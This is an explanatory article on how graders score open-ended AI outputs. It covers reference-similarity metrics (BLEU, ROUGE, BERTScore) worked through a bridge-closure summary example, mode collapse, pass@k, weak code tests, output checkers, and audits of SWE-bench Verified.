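# Grading open-ended AI outputs when many different answers are correct

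## What a grader must do when many answers are correct

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Developers grade that text to compare models and to train them. Training adjusts a model so that outputs with high grades become more likely and outputs with low grades become less likely. A grader is anything that gives an output a score or a verdict, such as a formula, a set of software tests, another language model or a person.

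Some grading is mechanical. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a spam filter, which has two possible answers for each email. Once people have decided the right label for every email and chosen a metric, any two evaluators will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions. A model that writes freely has no such short list of answers. Even when the answer is a one-word fact, "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" may both be right, but a program that requires an exact match will pass only one of them.

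### The valid set

The valid set of a prompt contains every acceptable answer to it. To mark an output right or wrong, a grader must decide whether it belongs to that set, and how hard this is depends on the task.

An arithmetic question such as 17 + 26 has one correct answer, apart from differences in formatting, but a request for a program that sorts a list of names has more correct answers than anyone could write down. Programmers can choose different variable names or a different method. *DivAlgo* (2026), a benchmark of the variety of algorithms in generated code, illustrates this with one problem and two correct solutions that need different amounts of time and memory. Repairs to existing software vary too. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) point out that engineers may have several valid ways to fix one security flaw,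 in different parts of the code. Programs are still manageable to grade because people can run them and check what they do.

A summary has to leave things out, and two careful editors will leave out different things. *PreSumm* (2025), a study of which documents are hard to summarize, describes some that have several almost unrelated themes, making it difficult to say which one a summary should put first. A summary that contradicts the source text is wrong whatever its other merits, but how much it may omit is a matter of judgment.

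There is no agreed boundary between correct and incorrect stories. A grader can't run a story like code or check it against a source. People have trouble agreeing even on whether two pieces of creative writing are meaningfully different. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sorted tasks into eight types and defined a meaningful difference between answers for each. Two solutions to a math problem may use different strategies but must reach the same result, while two riddles should differ in something like tone, theme or structure. The researchers then asked people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. The annotators' labels matched 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer, but only 74% of the time on creative writing.

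### Two ways to be wrong about Mill Bridge

Suppose a news item says that a council voted to close Mill Bridge for repairs until March, and that ferries will be free meanwhile. A user asks for a summary in one sentence. Here are three outputs:

- Output A: "The council closed Mill Bridge until March for repairs."
- Output B: "Ferry rides will be free while Mill Bridge is repaired."
- Output C: "The council closed Mill Bridge until May for repairs."

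A and B are both acceptable, and they report different halves of the news. C is false, but it differs from A by only one word, while A and B have no words in common except the name of the bridge.

A grader commits a false rejection when it marks B, a valid answer, as wrong or gives it a low score. It commits a false acceptance when it marks C, an invalid answer, as right or gives it a high score. Judging a grader requires both rates, because it could avoid all false rejections by passing every answer, or all false acceptances by failing every answer.

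The effect of a grading error depends on how the grade is used. When developers are only comparing models, false rejections make a model look worse than it is and may favor a rival whose phrasing happens to suit the grader. In training, errors change the model itself. If sentences like B keep getting low scores, the model will write fewer of them, even though nothing is wrong with them. False acceptances make sentences like C more common.

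### What a model has instead of an answer

Training can have this effect because a language model amounts to a probability distribution over every text it could write, rather than a store of one reply to each prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which has the first version of this distribution. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, moves probability from some outputs to others. It includes fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization (training on pairs in which one answer is better) and reinforcement learning, which rewards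 outputs according to their grades.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tracked this reshaping across the training stages of OLMo-2, a model family whose developers have released every stage. They asked for random draws with stated odds, such as a fair coin flip, and measured how far the model's answers strayed from those odds, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.411 after preference optimization, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

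It is less clear how much of this comes from post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions are already very similar after the first stage, fine-tuning on examples, and that base models converge on the same preferred outputs under certain prompts. On this account, the tendency is latent in the base model, and post-training reveals and amplifies it.

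Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when someone samples it many times on one prompt. Answers can differ in wording, meaning or method, and a difference in one isn't always a difference in another. For example, "Mill Bridge will shut for repairs until March" rewords output A without adding new content. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few of the valid answers it could give. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the prompt "Name a tree" up to eight times each, with an instruction to reply in one word. Oak made up 95% of the answers. Dropping the one-word instruction made no real difference.

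### Grading one output and grading a set

Every one of those oaks is correct. A grader that checks them one by one will give them full marks, and it should.

Measuring whether one output is good is different from measuring whether a set of outputs covers the good answers. If one model summarizing the Mill Bridge item returns A half the time and B half the time, and another returns A every time, both score 100%. Scoring more samples will not distinguish them. A model's average score is the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its score. A perfect grader gives valid outputs 1 and the rest 0, so the average equals the total probability that the model puts on the valid set, regardless of how the model spreads that probability within the set.

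*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) makes the same point about human judges. Suppose that human writing is spread evenly over some set of good sentences, and a judge who reads one sentence at a time must guess whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge doesn't know the model's probabilities, the sensible policy is to guess "person" whenever the sentence is in the set. The judge will then be wrong half the time, whether the model reproduces the human distribution perfectly or can return only one sentence from the set.

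Their experiments show how misleading the single-output view can be. They had a model write headlines for news stories at two temperatures. A lower temperature makes the model favor the most likely words. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the quality score, which was based on human ratings, from 0.58 to 0.92, a large improvement by that measure alone. But the diversity score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and a combined measure of how closely the model's headlines resembled human ones halved, from 0.53 to 0.26.

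Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, calculated how low coverage of the valid answers can fall even when every output is valid. An answer with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of not appearing in *N* samples, so the expected share of valid answers that appear is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* over all of them. If a prompt has 100 valid answers and a model gives each a probability of 1%, 100 samples will include about 63 of them. If two answers instead take 99% of the probability and the other 98 share the last 1%, the bound Chen and colleagues derived shows that 100 samples will include at most 3 different answers on average, and 1,000 samples at most 12.

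One test of whether real models behave this way used puzzles small enough to list every valid solution, such as finding all the diagrams of cause and effect that fit a set of observations. As the number of valid solutions grew, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often kept a high rate of valid answers, but they found a smaller share of the valid solutions.

More varied outputs don't make a model better unless those outputs are valid. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples on each of 22 tasks with many checkable answers, from base models and from their post-trained versions. Given only a description of the task, the post-trained models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time but averaged only 11.7 distinct valid answers. The base models' outputs were far more varied, but most were invalid, so they averaged just 5.8. When the prompt also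 included three examples, the base models averaged 44.2 distinct valid answers, compared with 20.7 for the post-trained models.

The distinction can also change which model a developer should choose. Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four models at several settings on five tasks, and counted how many different useful results each combination of model and settings produced over repeated attempts. In four of the five tasks, the combination that led after one attempt no longer led after all the attempts. In software repair, DeepSeek-V4-Flash led after one attempt, but GLM-4.7 led after ten, by about half a distinct repair per flaw. Two working repairs counted as distinct if they modified different functions.

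Whether a lack of variety matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one sentence about the bridge doesn't need a second, and variety is a defect in answers to a factual question. But an engineer choosing between repairs, or a writer looking for a premise, needs alternatives. A language model grader can look for them if its prompt includes several outputs and a question about their diversity, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that most standard training loops built on human feedback don't measure diversity. Its collapse then goes unnoticed while rewards rise and individual outputs score well.

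### How common such prompts are

The best available count of open-ended queries comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper mainly about how similar different models' answers are. For their dataset, Infinity-Chat, which also includes human ratings of answers, they took 37,426 queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4o sorted the queries by whether each had a single best response or several equally valid ones. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, a ratio of about three to one. GPT-4o then labeled the open-ended queries by type. A query could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

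| Type of open-ended query | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative content | 58.0% | "Generate a joke about electric vehicles." |
| Particular writing genres | 38.5% | Five tweets in the style of a named comic writer |
| Concept explanations | 23.6% | The benefits of hardwood flooring |
| Skill development | 23.5% | How to make a zombie game in Scratch |
| Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% | How economic inequality shapes international relations |
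| Hypothetical scenarios | 22.2% | How society might change if telepathy were possible |
| Problem solving | 19.3% | How to code an online forum |
| Brainstorming | 15.2% | A smartwatch feature for older people |

People mostly agreed with the sorting. Jiang and colleagues showed 100 of the open-ended queries to three annotators each, and for 89 of them, a majority called the query open-ended. The annotators agreed much less on how many reasonable answers a query had. For one query, one annotator put the number below 3 and the other two put it above 20.

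The three-to-one ratio covers only part of chatbot use. The filters kept only English, non-toxic queries to GPT-4 models that were between 15 and 200 characters long. The length limit alone excludes nearly every request containing an article to summarize or a page of code to fix. The queries classed as closed-ended also include well-scoped writing tasks, which have many valid answers in the sense used here.

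Broader surveys cover more uses but sort them by topic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of a representative sample of conversations. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that the same three still led in mid-2026. Writing tasks nearly always allow many answers, but a request for information may have one or dozens.

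## Scoring by similarity to reference texts

A developer can grade outputs by how closely they resemble one valid answer, called a reference text, instead of describing the whole set of valid answers. A person usually writes the reference text. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, call this the most common approach to automatic evaluation. Much of its appeal is that it saves time. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that people would need more than 3,000 hours to answer just a few questions about each summary in one large evaluation campaign. A computer can compare two short texts in a few milliseconds.

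Suppose the reference for the Mill Bridge item is identical to output A: "The council closed Mill Bridge until March for repairs." Output B, about the free ferries, is still a valid summary, and output C, which has May instead of March, is still false.

### BLEU

Researchers in machine translation introduced BLEU in 2002. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "Mill Bridge" is a 2-gram, or bigram.

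1. For each *n* from 1 to 4, find the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. This is the precision, *p*ₙ. An n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. Without clipping, the output "bridge bridge bridge" would have a single-word precision of 3/3. With clipping it has 1/3.
2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP), because a very short output can match perfectly while leaving out most of the content. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when the output is shorter.

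As a formula, BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4).

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, output C shares 8 of its 9 words with the reference, 6 of its 8 two-word runs, 4 of its 7 three-word runs and 3 of its 6 four-word runs. It is as long as the reference, so it gets no length penalty, and its BLEU score is 0.66. Output B shares two words and one two-word run, but no three-word or four-word runs. BLEU multiplies the four fractions together, so output B scores zero. "The council closed Mill Bridge" is true and matches part of the reference word for word, but it has only five words to the reference's nine. The length penalty reduces its score to 0.45, below that of output C, which is false.

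The zeros matter less in BLEU's original use, where the software adds up matches over a whole test set before dividing, so one sentence with a zero count can't make the whole score zero. To grade a single output, which training requires, developers use a smoothed version that replaces zero counts with small positive numbers.

### ROUGE

Lin designed ROUGE for summaries, where leaving things out is a common fault. ROUGE-N therefore measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. An output could get high recall just by being long, so evaluators now usually combine recall *R* with precision *P* in the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

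For single words, C has a recall and precision of 8/9, giving a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.89. B has a recall of 2/9 and a precision of 2/10, giving an F1 of 0.21.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police." Each candidate shares exactly one bigram with the reference, so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L correctly ranks the first higher, with 0.75 against 0.5, although the second still gets half the maximum score despite swapping the killer and the victim.

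| Score against a reference identical to A | Output B (valid) | Output C (false) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

Any pass mark low enough for B to pass is also low enough for C. Changing the pass mark only changes whether the grader wrongly rejects B, wrongly accepts C, or does both.

### BERTScore

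Counting exact words also penalizes paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars." The paper's alternative compares words by meaning. A language model such as BERT turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the tokens are.

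BERTScore calculates recall by finding the most similar output token for each reference token and averaging those similarities. It calculates precision the same way, but finds the most similar reference token for each output token. F1 then combines the two as before. An optional weighting makes rare words count more than common ones.

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b*, then converted each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). Rescaling doesn't change the rankings, but it makes scores easier to interpret. A raw BERTScore of 0.66 may be much less impressive than it looks, because unrelated sentences may score nearly as high.

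The method works well in translation. For systems translating German into English, BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, and BERTScore's F1 had 0.999. Both did much worse on Turkish into English, at 0.66 for BLEU and 0.50 for BERTScore, with only five systems to compare. But a translator chooses mainly the wording, while a summarizer also chooses the content, and matching by meaning doesn't solve that part of the problem. BERTScore can credit B for "repaired," which is close to "repairs," but nothing in the reference corresponds to free ferry rides. It may also score C too high, since March and May are both months and tend to appear in similar sentences.

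### More than one reference

Evaluators can collect several references to cover more of the correct answers. BLEU credits an n-gram if any reference contains it, and bases its brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the output. ROUGE compares the output with each reference separately and keeps the highest score. Some evaluators average the scores instead.

Suppose a second editor writes "Ferries will be free while Mill Bridge is closed." B shares seven words with this sentence, and its ROUGE-1 F1 rises from 0.21 to 0.74. Output C keeps its 0.89, because adding a reference can't lower the maximum score. So extra references reduce false rejections but don't reduce false acceptances. Averaging the scores does lower C, to 0.61, but it also lowers A from 1 to 0.67, because A is a perfect copy of one reference but doesn't resemble the other.

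Ito and colleagues note that many tasks need several references because people can express the same information in many equally good ways, and that scores based on few or poor references are unreliable. If one competent writer in ten would build a summary around a particular point, the chance that none of four independent references does so is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With eleven references it is still 31%. If only one writer in a hundred would make a given choice, eleven references miss it 90% of the time. Every answer to a story prompt may be rare, in which case no affordable number of references would cover them. Evaluators can get more out of a few references by splitting human summaries into separate facts and checking an output for each, but that is closer to grading against a list of criteria.

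### Checking the scores against readers

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) tested 14 metrics on summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that pairs news stories with the bullet points published alongside them. Three experts and five crowd workers rated summaries from 16 models from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance (how well they selected the important content). The metrics had eleven reference summaries per article, far more than usual.

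The researchers then compared each metric's ranking of the models with the experts' ranking, using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For relevance, ROUGE-1 scored 0.41, so it ordered about 71% of the pairs as the experts did. BERTScore's F1 scored 0.43, ROUGE-L 0.24 and BLEU 0.22. For coherence, ROUGE-L scored 0.07, little better than chance. Ranking individual summaries is harder than ranking whole models, as was done here, because a model's score is averaged over many summaries.

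The metrics did better on consistency, where ROUGE-3 had a tau of 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most of the models copied heavily from the article. Long verbatim matches are a sign of copying, and copied sentences are rarely false. The average length of the copied passages, which can be computed without a reference, had a tau of 0.65.

The experts' ratings also changed between rounds. Their first ratings had an agreement of 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they re-examined large disagreements and could see each other's scores. The crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'.

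Perhaps the most damaging result was that the experts rated the original reference summaries below a baseline that simply returned the first three sentences of the article. The references scored 3.77 for relevance and 3.26 for coherence, while the baseline scored 4.14 and 4.16. Many references were bullet points joined end to end, some with links to other stories still attached. A summary could therefore lose marks for differing from a reference that readers liked less.

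In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of BRIO, a model trained to imitate the reference summaries of each dataset. GPT-3 was given only an instruction to summarize in a set number of sentences. The comparison also included T0, which was trained on many tasks including summarization. For each of 100 new CNN stories and 100 new BBC stories, three people chose the best and worst summaries. By majority vote, GPT-3 had the best summary for 58% of the CNN stories and 57% of the BBC stories, compared with 36% and 20% for BRIO.

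ROUGE-L scores reversed that order. On 500 older CNN articles with references, GPT-3 scored 24.7 out of 100 and BRIO 31.4. On BBC articles, the scores were 20.6 and 41.0. That earlier ranking came from newer articles, because GPT-3 might have seen the older ones in training, but the models were the same. Both gaps exceed the roughly 5 ROUGE points that earlier work had treated as large enough to reflect a real human preference.

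The BBC references help explain why BRIO outscored GPT-3. The dataset's makers removed the first sentence of each story and used it as the summary. BRIO had learned to write sentences of that kind, and GPT-3 hadn't. T0 also outscored GPT-3 on the three datasets it had been trained on, but not on the fourth, which was missing from its training data. ROUGE was largely measuring whether a model had been trained to write in the style of the references.

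However, readers disagreed about which summary was best. All three agreed on GPT-3's for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one reader picked BRIO's for more than 60% of the CNN stories.

### Several doctors, one question

The models in those two studies are far out of date, and the studies' references were a by-product of news publishing. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and references that doctors wrote for that purpose. It contains patients' questions in English and Chinese. Questions about photographs of skin conditions and wounds have from two to more than four expert answers each, while text-only questions have one or two. Medical experts also rated the models' answers, and the researchers measured how well each automatic score tracked those ratings. The table shows the average of three standard correlation measures for the English questions.

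| Grader | Skin conditions | General health | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| A variant of BLEU | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore, best-matching reference | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge, shown the references | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

BERTScore clearly improves on word counting, and it comes close to the judge on general health questions. The older scores did better still in Chinese, where ROUGE-2 equaled the judges on skin conditions and BERTScore beat them on the text-only questions. Yim and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers. The Chinese ratings also measured consistency with the references, so it is less surprising that similarity to the references predicted them.

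In a second experiment, the researchers measured how a good human answer would score. They took one doctor's answer to each wound question and scored it as if it were a model's output, using the other two doctors' answers as references. In English, the doctors' answers averaged only 0.047 on BLEU and 0.44 on ROUGE-L, although the doctors found 97.5% of their colleagues' answers acceptable. Almost all of the gap between these scores and a perfect score was therefore due to legitimate differences between the doctors' answers.

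GPT-4o's answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on both metrics, at 0.062 and 0.45, although the experts rated them lower, at 0.86. GPT-4o had a small advantage because its answers were compared with three references instead of two. But in Chinese its ROUGE-L score was more than double the doctors', 0.50 against 0.23, while its expert rating was only 0.66. The extra reference is unlikely to explain that whole gap. A model that writes fluent, typical answers can score higher on these metrics than a specialist who words the same advice unusually.

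### BLEU as a training reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to train a chatbot and got good results, even though the problems described above make BLEU seem hopeless for this purpose.

One study measured how often automatic graders agreed with users' choices on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. BLEU, using five reference answers from strong language models, agreed with the user 74.2% of the time. A preference model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human choices for this task, agreed 76.7% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time.

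The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. On four instruction-following benchmarks, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training with the preference model raised it to 45.9, while random rewards raised it to only 35.3. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of answers, two of the researchers judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the competing model's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

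The quality of the references explains a good part of this. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement with users, while one from a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, worse than looking at length alone. Reference length also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, and agreement fell to 69.5%. These references were answers to the same request, unlike a headline sentence cut from a news story.

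The task here was also easier than in the Mill Bridge example. BLEU was used only to rank answers to the same prompt, so it didn't matter that all the scores were low. One user had asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer scored 0.18 and the worse one 0.10, both very low in absolute terms. But the better answer, like the reference, had the requested headings and the figure of 6.1 billion, while the other had wrong numbers. When a prompt specifies facts and format, the words an answer shares with the reference are often the ones that matter. Agreement was poor in mathematics, where correct expressions can look quite different.

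Some of the improvement comes from the references rather than from BLEU. Fine-tuning the same model directly on the reference answers for the same number of steps gave an average of 45.8, slightly better than training with the BLEU reward. This shows that good references provide a lot of useful training signal, and that even a crude comparison with them can capture it.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether training toward one reference had hurt creative work. By their measure it hadn't, since the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 on a set of creative tasks and the model trained with the preference model scored 67.2. But a judge graded only one answer per prompt, so a model that wrote the same story every time it was given a prompt could have scored as well.

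### Why the commonest answer wins

Similarity scoring favors some valid answers over others. Suppose 60% of people asked to summarize the Mill Bridge item write something like A, about the closure, and 40% write something like B, about the ferries. Let similarity be 1 between summaries of the same type and 0.2 between summaries of different types. The grader compares each output with one reference written by a randomly chosen person from this group.

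- A model that always writes A earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average.
- A model that always writes B earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.
- A model that matches the human mix earns 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.616.

A model that writes exactly as people do scores 0.064 lower on average than one that always repeats the majority's answer, A. If the model writes A a fraction *q* of the time, its average score is 0.52 + 0.16*q*, which is highest when *q* is 1. Training on this score would therefore push the model toward A at every step, although both answers are equally valid and the references are a fair sample of human writing.

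*SummScore* (2022), which proposed a different summarization metric, argued that overlap scores limit the diversity of the summaries models generate. Lin had earlier defended a form of ROUGE that gives extra weight to n-grams found in several references, on the ground that people normally prefer a summary closer to the consensus. Favoring consensus is reasonable when a reader wants one summary, but it becomes a problem when the same score shapes everything a model writes.

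Adding references weakens the pull toward A, but slowly. Under the best-match rule, A's advantage over B is still 0.16 with two random references, the same as with one. With five it falls to about 0.05, because nearly every set of five includes at least one reference of each type. With very many references, A and B would both score close to 1, so a model would gain nothing by dropping the ferries, or by restoring them if it had already dropped them.

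## Scoring code by running tests

As with summaries, a program's similarity to a reference is a poor measure of whether it is correct. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, and the reference is `return max(numbers)`. One model writes `return sorted(numbers)[-1]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the last item. Another writes `return min(numbers)`, which is wrong but looks more like the reference because it differs by only one word.

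CodeBLEU, a 2020 adaptation of BLEU for programs, is meant to compare more than wording. It averages four scores: ordinary BLEU, BLEU with extra weight on the programming language's keywords, the overlap between the two programs' syntax trees (the grammatical structure of the code), and the overlap in data flow (which values are used to calculate which others). Renaming a variable doesn't change the syntax and data-flow scores, but writing `min` instead of `max` doesn't change them either. The sorting version loses marks for its structure as well as its wording.

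Tests check what a program does rather than how it is written. A test consists of an input and a condition on the result, for example that the function must return 9 when given the list 3, 9, 4. The `max` and sorting versions both return 9 and pass this test, while the `min` version returns 3 and fails. The grader runs the program in an isolated environment with a time limit, and usually marks it correct only if it passes every test. A few tests can accept an unlimited number of valid programs, including ones the test writer never thought of.

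### pass@k

Code benchmarks often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. It suits cases where someone can try several programs and keep one that works.

To measure pass@*k*, evaluators draw more than *k* programs for each problem. They count the total, *n*, and the number that pass, *c*, then calculate how often a random choice of *k* programs from the *n* would include at least one that passes. If they measured pass@5 by drawing only five programs per problem and noting whether any passed, the result would depend heavily on luck.

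1. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* programs from *n*.
2. A choice contains no success only if all *k* programs come from the *n* − *c* that failed, which can happen in C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ways.
3. Dividing gives the share of choices with no success, so pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

If 3 of 10 programs pass, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to choose five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose any five programs. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, which is 0.3 here.

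A simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.832. It uses 0.3 as the model's exact success rate, although 0.3 is only an estimate from ten samples, and its results are too low on average. The formula with combinations is unbiased because any *k* of the *n* independent samples are themselves *k* independent samples.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@5 partly shows how much a model's attempts vary. A model that always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the others scores 0.3 on both, while a model with a 30% chance on every problem scores 0.3 on pass@1 and 0.83 on pass@5. Like an average score, though, pass@*k* doesn't show whether the successful solutions differ from each other.

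### Too few tests

If the only test for the largest-number function is the list 3, 4, 9, a program that returns the last item will pass, and so will one that always returns 9. These are false acceptances, which usually happen because there are too few tests.

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, is the best-known example of scoring code by running tests. Its few tests were written by hand. In 2023 the EvalPlus project generated about 80 times as many, mostly by altering existing test inputs. The added tests reduced models' pass@*k* by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading.

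Longer test suites can introduce new errors. The review reports that on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the original tests accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that an extended suite rejects. But when researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong.

Programming contest platforms such as Codeforces keep their tests secret, so researchers who collect the problems have to write new tests, which are often weaker. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for CodeContests, a widely used collection. A program that passes all its tests may still give a wrong answer on the real platform about 4% of the time, or run too slowly about 42% of the time. *CodeElo* instead uses a bot to submit each model's programs to Codeforces and read the verdict.

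### More than one right output

Tests accept any program that produces the expected output, but some problems have several correct outputs. Suppose a program must order three tasks, a, b, and c, and the only rule is that a and b must come before c. Both "abc" and "bac" are valid, but a test that accepts only "abc" will reject a correct program that prints "bac."

The remedy is a checker program, which verifies the required property instead of comparing the output with a stored answer. For this problem a checker would:

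1. read the tasks and rules from the test input;
2. confirm that the output contains every task exactly once;
3. confirm, for every rule, that the task that should come earlier does.

The test accepts "abc" and "bac" and rejects "acb," in which b comes after c. Storing every valid output would also work for three tasks, but not for many more, since ten tasks with no ordering rules have 10!, or 3,628,800, valid orders.

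Such problems are common. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they make up about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, and Quan and colleagues estimate about 30%. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 34,757 Python problems from a training dataset and found that 14.57% needed a checker. About four-fifths of these had several valid outputs, and the rest had decimal answers that only needed to be close enough. When the researchers required an exact match on these problems, 59.01% of the known correct solutions failed.

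To measure how accurately CodeContests grades code without checkers, Wang and colleagues ran its tests on 1.72 million real contest submissions whose correct verdicts they already knew. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the tests failed at least 90% of the correct submissions. The two main causes were the lack of checkers and invalid test inputs. About a third of the automatically generated inputs broke the problems' own rules, for example by including two tasks that each had to come before the other.

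Some researchers exclude every problem that needs a checker (a program that decides whether an output is valid), as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) did. This makes the verdicts more reliable, but it also removes the problems on which correct programs can give different outputs.

Others have language models write the checkers, with mixed accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tried four models on 27 hard contest problems. The resulting checkers accepted 90% to 96% of the correct submissions but rejected only 84% to 89% of the incorrect ones. For example, a checker for the task-ordering problem that skipped step 2 would accept an empty output, because an empty output breaks no rule about order. When a model reviewed and repaired the checkers for *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), most changes tightened lenient checks like this one or adjusted the tolerance for small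 numerical errors. Wang and colleagues found that checkers more often rejected correct answers than accepted incorrect ones. Even so, *CodeHacker* (2026) later refined checkers from the same dataset because they were too weak.

On problems that need a checker, even an imperfect one provides a much better training signal than exact matching. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed exact matching. Training with exact matching raised its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, from 25.1% to 27.2%, while training with checkers raised it to 33.2%. When the model was trained on a full dataset of 26,000 problems, only about a tenth of which needed a checker, the advantage shrank to one or two percentage points.

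### Tests written for somebody else's fix

Unlike a contest problem, a bug report rarely specifies exactly what a program should output. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It must write a patch, a set of changes to that code. The grader then runs hidden tests that fail on the old code but should pass once the issue is resolved, along with hidden tests that already pass and should continue to.

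The developers who resolved the issue wrote its tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and they had no reason to allow for every other working fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove unfair problems. The company hired 93 developers to review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each. In 61.1% of the problems, at least one reviewer thought the tests might reject valid solutions. One test required the exact wording of a warning, which the project's developers had chosen in a discussion that models couldn't see. OpenAI kept 500 problems that no reviewer seriously objected to and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

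Eighteen months later, OpenAI found that many unfair problems remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 of the 500 problems. The auditors chose these because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

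| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All serious faults | 59.4% | 82 |

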